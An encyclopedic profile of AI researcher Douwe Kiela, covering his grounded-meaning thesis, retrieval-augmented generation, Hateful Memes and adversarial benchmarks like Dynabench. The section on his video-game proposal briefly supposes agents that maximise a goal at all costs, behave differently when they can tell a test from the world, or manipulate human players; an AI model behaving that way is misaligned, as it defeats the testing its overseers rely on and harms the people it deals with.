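# Douwe Kiela: career, research and public views, from Cambridge to Google DeepMind

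## Education and the Cambridge thesis on grounded meaning, to 2016

Douwe Kiela (born 1986 in Amsterdam) is an AI researcher who studies how computers can represent what words mean, how to test language models, and how to tie their answers to documents. He finished a master's degree in logic at the University of Amsterdam in 2011 and submitted his doctoral thesis at Cambridge in July 2016. That year he joined Facebook AI Research, where he worked on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a language model fetches relevant documents and writes its answer from them. He also led Dynabench there, a platform on which people write new test questions against the best current models. In January 2022 he became director of research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, and soon afterwards an adjunct professor at Stanford. He founded Contextual AI with Amanpreet Singh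 in 2023 and was its chief executive until May 2026, when he left for Google DeepMind as one of more than 20 researchers the lab recruited from the company, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026).

### From philosophy to computer science

Kiela's first degree, at Utrecht, combined cognitive artificial intelligence with philosophy. He came to his next, a master's in logic at Amsterdam, partly by accident. He told the story to Chris Potts and Dhara Yu (2022) in *Podcast episode*, in front of a Stanford class that Potts, a linguist, was teaching. At a pub quiz in Hanoi, Kiela met a man who was in Vietnam to recruit students for the program, and he signed up after the man called it the most difficult master's in the world.

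In his Amsterdam thesis, *Variable Binding in Biologically Plausible Neural Networks*, Kiela (2011) worked on getting a neural network to do logic. General rules depend on variable binding. In "for every x, if x is a dog, then x is an animal", for example, both x's have to stand for the same thing. Earlier attempts had mostly stopped at propositional logic, which has no such variables. Eleven years later he still called the old work on logic networks brilliant, but thought it clearly did not scale.

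During the master's he also spent a semester at New York University to work with David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for writing on consciousness. He enjoyed the seminar on language and mind, but concluded that pure philosophy is probably not very interesting unless it connects to the real world. He felt that a philosopher who could do logic needed "a real degree in something". He applied to Stanford for Symbolic Systems and to Cambridge for Advanced Computer Science, and both accepted him. Stanford was very expensive, while Cambridge offered a grant that covered tuition and housing, so Kiela, who describes himself as a stingy Dutchman, chose Cambridge. He stayed on for a doctorate under the computational linguist Stephen Clark.

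### Word vectors and what they leave out

The doctoral thesis, which the university published as Kiela (2017), in *Deep embodiment*, starts from distributional semantics, the practice of representing a word's meaning by the words that tend to appear near it in text. In the simplest version a program reads a large body of text and counts, for each word, how often every other word turns up within a few places of it. That list of counts is the word's vector. Raw counts give too much weight to words like "the", which turn up next to everything, so researchers usually replace each count with the pointwise mutual information of word $w$ and neighbour $c$:

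$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

This is high when the two occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. To compare two words, one takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Suppose "dog" appears 4 times near "bark" and 3 times near "road", "puppy" appears 8 and 6 times, and "truck" appears 0 and 5 times. Dog and puppy then have a cosine of 1, because their vectors point the same way, though one is twice as long. Dog and truck have a cosine of 0.6. The method Kiela mostly used, skip-gram, trains a small neural network to predict a word's neighbours instead of counting them, but it rests on the same assumption and learns much the same thing.

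The thesis checks whether such numbers reflect meaning by comparing them with human judgements. Its most important test is MEN, a list of 3,000 word pairs built from 751 words. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged how related the two words in each pair are. Bakery and bread have a rating of 0.96, and daisy and violet 0.76. A model's score is the Spearman correlation between its cosines and the human ratings. Only the order of the pairs counts, so a model that ranks all 3,000 as people do scores 1, and one whose ranking is unrelated to theirs scores about 0.

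MEN is a static benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare models. Fixing the questions makes results from different papers comparable, but it also makes every result depend on which questions were chosen. MEN's creators wanted to study models that combine words with pictures, so they picked words that people often use to label images. The list therefore leans towards concrete things, where pictures are most likely to help.

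Kiela objects that text vectors define words only through other words. He illustrates this with John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to turn incoming Chinese symbols into good Chinese replies. Most people feel that the person understands nothing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into the grounding problem of how anyone could know what a symbol means if it is defined only by other symbols. There is also a practical problem, since researchers had found that text models often fail to capture plain facts, such as that bananas tend to be yellow.

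Kiela finds the "robot reply" the most convincing of the standard replies to Searle. According to this reply, the person in the room does not understand, but symbols could still get their meaning from contact with the world, through seeing, tasting or making the things they name. Grounding, in this sense, means tying words to something outside the text model. Cognitive scientists disagree about how much of human meaning depends on the senses. Kiela takes the middle position that sensory information is part of a word's meaning, but that each sense stores its share separately and the mind combines them later. This position is also convenient for engineers, who can build the parts one at a time and join them.

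### Adding pictures

The first experiments came out of an internship at Microsoft Research in New York, and Kiela published them with the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou in 2014. For each word, Kiela took up to 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted by what they show. He fed each picture through a neural network that had already been trained to sort photographs into 1,512 categories. He had removed the final layer, which scores the categories, and kept the 6,144 numbers produced by the layer before it. He averaged these numbers over all the pictures of dogs, for example, to get a visual vector for "dog". He then scaled the visual vector and the word's text vector to the same length and joined them end to end.

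For comparison, he did the same with the "bag of visual words" features that earlier researchers had used, which describe a picture by sorting small patches of it into 100 types and counting each type. On the full MEN test, text alone scored 0.64. Adding the older features left the score at 0.64, while adding the neural features instead raised it to 0.70. The full test includes words for which ImageNet had no pictures, and the visual half of their vectors was all zeros. Among pairs where both words had pictures, the neural features raised the score from 0.62 to 0.72.

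Words that people use to tag the same photograph, such as "dog" and "grass", end up sharing pictures, so a model could link them without learning anything from the pixels. Kiela checked for this on a second image collection, whose tags came from an online guessing game. When he kept the labels fixed and changed only the image features, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.71, so the improvement came from the features.

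The text vectors were the weaker part of the work. They were built from about half a billion words, and Kiela himself says that others had reported better ones. He lost access to the Microsoft vectors and network when the internship ended, so he reran the work with larger text vectors, three public image networks, and only ten pictures per word from Google or Bing. Text alone now scored 0.68, and text with pictures scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The improvement held across all three networks and both search engines, which is good evidence that it was real. It was smaller than before, but this can't be attributed to the better text vectors alone because so much else had changed.

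### Sound and smell

Almost everyone in the field had grounded meaning only in vision, but Kiela also used sound. He took recordings from FreeSound, a site where users upload and tag audio, and trained a network to recognise them. The sound vectors put a sneeze near a cough because the two noises are similar, whereas text vectors put "gallop" near "neigh" because both words are about horses.

The smell model represented smells without a neural network. Kiela scraped the flavours and fragrances catalogue of the chemical supplier Sigma-Aldrich, which lists the materials that produce each smell. He collected 137 smell labels, such as melon, anise and beer, and described each by its chemical compounds, as a text model describes a word by its neighbours. He weighted the resulting table of smells and compounds with the same mutual-information formula and compressed it to a few dozen dimensions.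 The nearest neighbours of "bacon" in the model are smoky, roasted, coffee and mesquite.

To test the smell vectors, he had two annotators mark the word pairs in MEN in which both things have a distinctive smell, which left 311. The catalogue covered 35 of them, and on those the compressed smell vectors scored 0.53 and the text vectors 0.40.

That is a very small test. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.53 from 35 pairs has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, which easily includes the text score. Kiela also chose the best number of dimensions, about 30, by testing different sizes on the same 35 pairs. This somewhat inflates the result, although earlier smell research had already arrived at about 32. To cover more words, he then learned a mapping from text vectors to smell vectors and applied it to words missing from the catalogue. On all 311 smell pairs, the mapped vectors scored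 0.51, against 0.38 for text. But for any word outside the catalogue, the mapped vector contains only text information, reweighted using the smell information in the 137 labels.

On the full MEN dataset, text scored 0.78, smell 0.46 and the two combined 0.69, as might be expected when most pairs have nothing to do with smell. Kiela later told Potts and Yu that the smell representations were more accurate than the linguistic ones of the time, but this holds only for words related to smell. The text vectors came from about 100 billion words of news, some 200 times as much as in the first picture experiment, and they beat the 0.70 that text and pictures had reached together. The comparison shows how much a large quantity of text could achieve even in 2016, but not that pictures are useless, since they might have improved these vectors too.

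### Raising agents in video games

None of this work covered touch, which no catalogue supplies. Kiela reasoned that to learn what "bumping into a wall" means as humans do, an agent probably has to bump into walls. Robots can do that, but far too slowly for learning methods that need millions of examples. He therefore closed the thesis by proposing to train AI agents inside video games. He restated the proposal in *Virtual Embodiment* (Kiela, Bulat and colleagues, 2016), a short workshop paper written with Clark and two Cambridge colleagues.

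Kiela found no existing game suitable, and his thesis lists twelve properties that one would need. Humans and artificial agents should both be able to play, and the agents should be able to keep learning from each other when no humans are playing. The game should present sight, sound and language simultaneously. Its world should be unpredictable enough that memorising patterns fails, and success should require planning. Language should be central, because Kiela thinks people too easily overestimate the intelligence of agents that cannot talk. The game's aims should be benign, which rules out shooting games. It should have several objectives, and its rules should slightly favour humans, so that agents gain no advantage from their superior memory and have to learn from the people they play with.

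Kiela made a safety argument for the proposal, calling the benefit "arguably of existential importance". He argued that people could use a virtual world to work out, without risk, which ethical rules artificial agents must follow, and so ensure that the agents behave as desired in the real world. This would weed out "paperclip maximizers", a term that goes back to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Kiela cites. It refers to an imagined, highly capable AI that takes over the planet's resources, not out of malice but because its designers mistakenly made its only goal to produce as many paperclips as possible.

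The proposal is strongest on bad behaviour, which would probably carry over from a game to the real world. If an agent uses up everything on the map to raise its score, its designers learn something true about its objective without anyone getting hurt. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because an observer can't tell whether the agent has good goals or the game just gives it no opening to do harm. For example, a paperclip maximizer will look like a diligent factory manager in a game that offers no way to seize a planet's resources.

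Some of the twelve properties make this worse. A game that cancels out the machines' advantages over people is a poor test of how machines would use those advantages. Having several objectives helps less than it seems to, because Kiela allows them to be combined into one weighted "super-objective", and a designer can get the weights wrong as easily as a single goal. An agent that can tell a game from the world might also behave differently in each.

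Kiela's answer to part of this is that the game should grow more complex along with the agents, narrowing the gap between the game and the world. Kiela and colleagues described six types of increasing complexity, from agents that act on a world they can partly or fully see to agents that plan together under several goals in an unpredictable one. They judged that most work had not got past the second type. But a game rich enough to be a realistic test, with human players talking to capable agents all day, is no longer free of risk, because an agent that can manipulate players is already acting on real people. The workshop paper makes the more modest claim that a virtual world is a testing ground with no immediate damage to the physical one. That claim seems right, but the thesis's word "ensure" seems too strong, and neither text reports an experiment on the question.

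### Can text alone give meaning?

Kiela wrote that artificial general intelligence will have to be multimodal "almost by necessity", meaning that it must combine text with other input such as images or sound. This claim underlies both the experiments and the game, and he acknowledged that it was an assumption. His open problems include whether perception adds something that text cannot supply, or whether researchers could "get away with" ever more text.

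By 2022 language models had been trained on far more text, and Potts pressed Kiela on grounding. Potts said he was on Kiela's side, but pointed out that people blind from birth can reason richly and accurately about colour words. If they can do that without ever seeing a colour, perhaps a model that has only read about the world can get something like grounding too.

Kiela replied that blind people still share a world with everyone else through hearing and the sense of their own bodies. A few such connections are enough to tie the first words to things, and language can then "fill in the rest". Without any connection, those first words are never tied to things. As an example of what text leaves out, he gave the smell of coffee, which nobody needs to describe because everyone knows it.

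The reply works for blind people because they do not learn from text alone, so they cannot show that text alone is enough. It also sets a fairly low bar for meaning. Kiela still hoped, as he had in the thesis, to see every modality in a single model. But he thought meaning strictly requires only some shared experience of the world, "maybe not as much as some people think", and he accepted that a concept like democracy may need no direct grounding. The reply also does not show that a system with no senses must fail, since showing that would require looking at such systems.

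In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the same instructions that people had followed to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales had no direct link to a sense or a movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much a person experiences "flower" by smelling, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text only, while GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from text and images. All four models have long been superseded.

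GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the human average, so a model can learn a lot from text alone. The researchers also measured how well one person's ratings matched another's, and counted the cases, one per model per scale, in which a model matched people at least as well. Models did so in 16 of 28 cases on the seven non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. The two text-only models accounted for none of the six successes on the senses and bodily action.

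This is close to what Kiela's coffee example predicts, but the ratings measure only a model's reports about words. A model could rate the smell of flowers badly and still use the word "flower" well. Images seem to help. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely related to sight, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in the gains. For Gemini's gains over PaLM, the figure was 26%. However, the companies disclose little about training, and Xu and colleagues could not separate the effect of images from other changes between models.

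GPT-4 had all six of the sensory and bodily successes. On touch, and on actions with the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with one another, although it had never touched anything. That looks like Kiela's "fill in the rest", with pictures as the first connection. But Gemini had also learned from pictures, and it did far worse on both scales.

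## Facebook AI Research and retrieval-augmented generation, 2016 to 2021

Kiela joined Facebook AI Research as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2016 and left in December 2021, according to his career profile on The Org. He became a research scientist there in 2017, according to DeepAI's page on him.

Kiela's thesis had tied single words to pictures, sounds and smells. At Facebook he turned to conversation, because he thought words also get their meaning from what people do with them. In *Adventures in Multimodal Machine Learning*, the slides for a later talk, he connects this idea to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that the meaning of many words is their use in the language. Wittgenstein called language together with the actions around it a "language-game", and Kiela and his colleagues built such games for software.

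### A tourist, a guide and a translator

*Talk the Walk* (2018), which Kiela wrote with de Vries, Shuster and colleagues, introduced a two-player game set in New York. One player, the tourist, sees 360-degree photographs of a street corner but has no map. The other, the guide, has a map and knows the target corner but can't see where the tourist is. The map has no street names, only general labels such as "bar" or "bank". The two type messages to each other until the guide thinks the tourist has arrived, and they get three attempts. Paid workers succeeded in 76.7% of the games they finished, and the researchers collected more than 10,000 successful dialogues.

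Models that tried to recognise landmarks in the photographs barely beat chance, so the researchers gave the artificial tourist the correct labels for each corner, an assumption they called "perfect perception". They had thus done by hand what Kiela's thesis was about, getting from pixels to a word like "bar". The tourist then wandered at random and reported to the guide, which guessed the location. The best pair succeeded 88.3% of the time, more often than people, but the comparison is unfair because the human tourists had to read the photographs themselves. These agents also sent each other strings of numbers that they had learned to use in training. With English messages the best pair managed 50.0%, where random guessing would give 18.75% (three guesses among 16 corners).

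People can't read a private code of numbers, and even agents that start out with English tend to drift away from it when training rewards only success at a task. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela measured this drift with a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on how probable the correct German sentence is given the English message, so the message doesn't have to stay English. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

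After the agents trained together, the German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, but the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The researchers then added two scores to the reward. A language model rated how plausible the message was as English, and an image model rated how well it matched a photograph of the scene. They illustrated the need for both with the message "2 elephants and 1 lion". A language model alone would give a high score to "democracy is a political system", which is good English but unrelated to the animals. Comparing the sentence with a picture of them would rule it out.

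With the language model, the English recovered to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on which texts the model was trained on. Adding images raised this to between 23.7 and 26.2, while images without the language model brought it only to 14.2. Shared images therefore reduced drift, but most of the recovery came from the language model. The one or two points that images added were about as large as the variation between training runs, although they passed a significance test.

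Kiela later stopped working on agents that invent a language from scratch. He told Potts and Yu that this "really just becomes an optimization question", and that information theory textbooks already explain much of what researchers were finding. He still thought interaction was the way forward, provided the agents started with natural language.

### Hateful Memes

In tests that combined pictures and text, models often answered questions about an image correctly without using the image, because the wording gave away the likely answer. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test designed to prevent this. The task is to decide whether a meme, here a picture with a caption, is hate speech, meaning an attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Amanpreet Singh, who later founded Contextual AI with Kiela, was a co-author.

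The researchers explain the idea with a meme that is mean but not hateful. The caption "love the way you smell today" and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless, but together they are an insult. A model could still take a shortcut by learning which captions or pictures usually appear in hateful memes. To prevent this, annotators looked for matched harmless versions of each hateful meme, which the researchers called "benign confounders". In the skunk example, replacing the skunk with roses turns the caption into a compliment, while changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a statement of fact. A model that reads only captions would classify the skunk and rose versions the same way, so it would get one of them wrong.

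The finished dataset had 10,000 memes made with licensed stock photographs, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each. Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would score about 50%. Models given only the picture scored at most 52.7%, and a model given only the caption scored 62.8%. The best model given both scored 69.5%, while trained people scored 84.7%.

The test set only partly blocked the shortcut, though. Memes that are hateful only when image and caption are combined make up 40% of it, but harmless memes that reuse a hateful meme's caption make up just 20%. A model that reads only captions could therefore reach 80% in theory, by getting everything right except those harmless memes, so a score below 80% alone doesn't show that a model combines image and caption. The best model using both beat the caption-only model by almost seven points, which is better evidence.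 People also agreed only moderately about which memes were hateful, so some of their 15% error rate probably reflects disagreement about the definition.

Facebook followed the paper with a $100,000 competition on a new set of memes. Velioglu and Rose came third of 3,173 participants with an accuracy of 76.5% (*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, 2020). Kiela summed up the competition in his slides as "still far from solved".

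### How retrieval-augmented generation works

In May 2020, the same month as the meme paper, Kiela and 11 co-authors released *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), the work for which he is best known. A language model normally stores facts in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These facts are hard to update, and nobody can look up where an answer came from. The team gave the model a second store of facts that people can read and edit.

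This store is the document index. The researchers cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a neural network turned each passage $z$ into a vector $d(z)$. The retriever uses a second network to turn the question $x$ into a vector $q(x)$, and looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with it. These scores also decide how much weight each passage gets:

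$$p(z\mid x)\propto \exp\big(d(z)\cdot q(x)\big)$$

The generator, a language model called BART with about 400 million parameters, reads the question together with one passage and gives a probability to each possible answer $y$. The system does this for every retrieved passage and adds up the results:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The sum is approximate because it covers only the top few passages, 5 or 10 during training, and ignores the other 21 million.

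Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the retriever finds a passage about Canberra, with weight 0.7, and one about Sydney, with weight 0.3. After reading the Canberra passage, the generator gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05. After reading the Sydney passage, it gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The totals are

$$p(\text{Canberra})=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$$

$$p(\text{Sydney})=0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.6=0.215$$

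so the system answers "Canberra".

The same formula trains the retriever. The Canberra passage contributes 0.63 of the 0.69, or 91%, which is more than its weight of 70%. Training to make the right answer more probable therefore also raises that passage's weight, without anyone marking it as the right passage. However, other researchers had already trained the retriever on questions paired with passages that contain the answers. Lewis and colleagues continued training only the question network and the generator. They kept the passage vectors fixed because changing them would have meant repeatedly rebuilding the index.

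This version, RAG-Sequence, uses one passage at a time for a whole answer. Another version, RAG-Token, repeats the sum for every token (a word or piece of a word), so one sentence can draw on several passages. When writing a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title "The Sun Also Rises" and on another to begin "A Farewell to Arms". After the first token of each title, the passages had little effect, because BART could complete the titles from its own training.

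### What the tests found

The main test was Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, where an answer counts only if it exactly matches a reference answer. RAG-Sequence got 44.5% right. T5, a model that answered from its parameters alone, got 34.5% with 11 billion parameters, about 21 times RAG's number of trainable parameters. A smaller T5, closer to RAG's size, got 28.9%.

RAG improved much less on systems that already used retrieval. The best of these, which copied its answers from passages, scored 41.5%, and it beat RAG by 57.9% to 56.8% on one version of another test, TriviaQA. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, a system that copies would always fail, but RAG was still right 11.8% of the time.

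RAG's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of its search. On the development questions for Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0%, which fell to 41.2% when the researchers stopped training the retriever and to 31.8% when they replaced it with a standard search method based on shared words. In an interview published by Snorkel AI, Kiela later said that what people now call RAG is "almost a baseline" in the original paper. He seems to have meant something like the version in which the retriever was not trained further.

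To test whether the system's knowledge came from its index, Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leaders' positions that had changed hands between the 2016 and 2018 copies, and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Swapping the index changed the system's answers without retraining, though even with the right index it got about three in ten of these simple questions wrong.

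### Retrieval and hallucination

A model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that its sources or the facts do not support. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff, Kiela and colleagues tested whether retrieval reduces hallucination in chat. They had several systems write the next reply in conversations on topics absent from the training data, then asked annotators to judge 100 replies. Besides RAG, they tested FiD-RAG, in which the generator reads all the retrieved passages together.

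| System | Passages retrieved | Replies with a hallucination | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The annotators were researchers from the same lab, and 100 replies are too few to separate 7.9% from 9.6%, but the fall from 68.2% is far too large to be chance. Annotators also found the replies less engaging, which Shuster and colleagues attributed to some models sticking too closely to the retrieved text. FiD-RAG hallucinated more than twice as often when given 25 passages instead of 5.

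In 2022 Potts asked Kiela to bet on the best way to answer questions from the web, either one giant language model that holds everything in its parameters or a model that can search a separate store. Kiela chose the separate store, admitting he was biased. His first reason was that the owner of an index controls what goes into it, and so what the system should treat as true, whereas with a model trained on the whole internet one can only hope that it memorises the right things. He also told Potts and Yu that retrieval makes sources visible, so "you know why it's saying this". He imagined a company like Facebook keeping one large, high-quality index, with each team training its own small model to read from it.

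The argument about control seems right, and the test with world leaders supports it. The argument about sources is weaker, because a retrieved passage shows what the model was given, which may not be why it gave its answer. BART completed Hemingway's titles without retrieved text, and RAG sometimes answered correctly when no passage contained the answer. A reader can still check the answer against the passage, which is probably the more useful benefit.

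Retrieval also fails when it finds the wrong passage. If the weights in the Australian example were swapped, "Sydney" would win by 0.435 to 0.41, even though the Canberra passage had been retrieved too. Or the passage can be out of date. In the chat study, FiD-RAG called the footballer Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they published. A model can also depart from good passages. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, Lewis and colleagues saw the retriever "collapse" and fetch the same documents for every input, after which the generator learned to ignore them.

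This is also a different kind of grounding from the one in Kiela's thesis. Retrieval ties an answer to a document, which is only more text. This can make a model's statements more accurate, but having more text to consult would not help the person in Searle's Chinese room understand Chinese.

### Who deserves the credit for RAG?

Later biographies often say Kiela pioneered RAG or led the team behind it. NVIDIA, an investor in Contextual AI, credits the RAG paper to "Kiela and his team" in its profile of the company, *From RAG to Richness*. The paper lists Patrick Lewis first and Kiela last of 12 authors. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often a senior researcher who supervised it.

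Kiela probably had a senior role. The second author, Ethan Perez, was at New York University, and Kiela later called him "my PhD student". But Lewis and the second-to-last author, Sebastian Riedel, were both at University College London as well as Facebook. The paper doesn't say who supervised whom or who had the idea.

Other accounts put Lewis first. WWT's *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*, a reprint of another NVIDIA article, calls Lewis the lead author. In it Lewis apologises for the acronym and says the team "would have put more thought into the name" had they known how far "our work" would spread. The 2021 chat study, which Kiela wrote with four others, says that "Lewis et al." introduced RAG. Kiela was also modest in 2022, when he told Potts that he "was involved in" RAG and brought it up only to explain his bias.

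"Pioneered" also needs some care because RAG had close predecessors. Lewis and colleagues cite two recent systems, ORQA and REALM, that already trained a retriever together with a language model, though only to extract answers from text. They extended this to models that generate their own wording, showed that one design worked on many tasks, and named the method. It is fairest to describe Lewis as the lead author and Kiela as a senior co-author. Kiela may have led part of the work, but a biography that credits him with RAG and leaves out Lewis is misleading.

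## Testing models with people in the loop, from Facebook to Hugging Face, 2019 to 2022

While working on retrieval, Kiela grew dissatisfied with how his field measured progress. Its static benchmarks kept becoming saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), on which Kiela was the last author, recounts that computers took about 15 years to come close to people at reading MNIST's handwritten digits and about 7 to beat them on ImageNet. GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, remained useful for about a year.

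Yet the same models failed on simple cases, often because they had learned shortcuts of the kind that Kiela also tried to block in Hateful Memes. In one early set of questions about pictures, "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "how many". Kiela's remedy was dynamic benchmarking, in which people write new examples in each round of testing to try to fool the current best models.

### Adversarial NLI

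In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a short passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

Nie and colleagues gave workers on Mechanical Turk a passage and one of the three answers. The worker had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model would give a different one. After each attempt the worker saw the probability the model gave each answer and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

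Whenever the model got an example wrong, two other people checked it, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The team then trained a stronger model on the new data, including examples the old model had answered correctly, and began the next round. They built the test sets only from confirmed model errors.

The first round used Wikipedia passages and the model BERT. The second used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, and picked one at random for each turn so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third added news, fiction, debates and how-to guides. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of all examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, then rose to 8.6% in the third. The rise probably came from the more varied texts, because the rate on the third round's Wikipedia passages was only 6.9%.

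After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on their test sets, where guessing gives 33%. It scored 92.6% on SNLI, an older static benchmark for the same task. RoBERTa is long outdated, but the gap illustrated Kiela's point that a model could score high on a benchmark and still have many weaknesses.

Some of the gap was by design, since a model will do very badly on a test made only of its own errors. This is why BERT scored zero on the first round's test. A version of RoBERTa given only the statements, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two rounds, within three points of the version given both. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the tests were. It also means that RoBERTa's small margin above chance on those rounds came mostly from a shortcut, the wording of the statements.

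### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website with four tasks. Its main measure was the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors confirmed by other people divided by the number of examples written.

| Task | What the model does | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | judges whether a statement follows from a passage | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
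| Question answering | picks out the answer in a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment | labels a text positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | decides whether a text is hateful | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

For inference, 33.24% of 170,294 examples is about 56,600 confirmed errors. The first three rounds came from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues reported a rate of 9.52% on about 169,000 examples, or about 16,100 confirmed errors. A thousand or so extra examples can't add 40,000 errors, so the two papers seem to have counted differently. Comparing their rates therefore doesn't show that models got worse.

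The error rates of different tasks aren't comparable either, as Kiela and colleagues warned, because the models and interfaces differed. The writers also differed, since the hate speech team hired and trained its own analysts while Adversarial NLI used crowd workers. The 43.90% rate for hate speech may therefore reflect more skilled writers as much as a weaker model. The hate speech team retrained its model after every round, and the error rate fell. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

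Kiela told Potts and Yu in 2022 that the validated error rate was a much more meaningful signal than accuracy on "a usually very arbitrary test set". But he admitted that fooling Dynabench's question-answering model by then took "very contrived, not very interesting examples", and that this kind of task was basically solved for Wikipedia passages. A high error rate can therefore mean that a model is poor, or only that determined people can still find odd cases.

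### Objections and replies

Kiela and colleagues answered a list of objections and conceded a good deal. They called unnatural examples "a real risk", since people trying to trick a machine don't write as they normally would. In the sentiment task, they had some workers edit real product and service reviews instead of inventing sentences, which produced more varied language. They also recommended testing on ordinary examples alongside the adversarial ones.

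Another worry was that the examples depend too much on the model in the loop. The people writing the examples look for that model's weaknesses, which a different model may not share. Kiela and colleagues proposed attacking several different models at once, assuming that together they come close enough to the real difficulties of a task. They accepted that they had "no guarantees" for models that didn't exist yet.

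If the questions keep changing, scores from different years are also hard to compare. They first answered that translation contests already changed their test sets regularly and researchers coped. They also advised keeping the old rounds, because question writers who focus on the newest weakness might otherwise let old ones return. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave a better answer in *Dynaboard*. Researchers uploaded the model itself, not just its score, so the platform could run old models on new questions. This solves the problem only for models whose makers are willing to upload them.

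Dynaboard also ranked models on speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. By default, these four shared half the weight, and accuracy or a similar measure had the other half, but users could change the weights. To measure fairness, the platform changed "he" to "they", or "James" to "Jamal", and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. A model that gives the same answer to everything would get a perfect fairness score, and Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the measure was imperfect.

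An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, a later static benchmark. Kiela and colleagues bet that a harder test would last long enough to justify the extra cost. They also expected costs to rise with each round, because better models are harder to fool.

The sharpest criticism came from outside the project, in Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They agreed that the standard tests were broken but objected to adversarial filtering, which builds a test from examples that some model gets wrong. Such a test leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if it is an essential part of the task. A new model can also rank higher just by making different mistakes from the old one, even if it is no better overall.

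Adversarial NLI's own results fit this. RoBERTa scored higher than another model, XLNet, on SNLI, by 92.6% to 91.8%, and on MultiNLI as well. But XLNet scored higher on the two rounds in which workers had tried to fool RoBERTa, by 50.7% to 48.9% and 48.3% to 44.4%.

Potts, a co-author of Dynabench, suggested to Kiela that keeping every example, including those that fooled no model, would meet Bowman's concern. Kiela replied that Adversarial NLI had deliberately filtered its test set, as "a bit of a reality check" for the field. That seems to justify filtering for a one-off demonstration, but not for a ranking. The validated error rate avoids much of the criticism if writers try to fool each model separately, because no model then gains an advantage from examples chosen for another's mistakes. This method is similar to the adversarial competitions that Bowman and Dahl thought could be useful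 alongside ordinary tests.

Their main proposal was better static benchmarks that would cover the whole task, have reliable answers, discourage social bias and be large enough to detect small improvements. Detecting small improvements gets expensive, because telling 98.0% accuracy from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as telling 80% from 81%.

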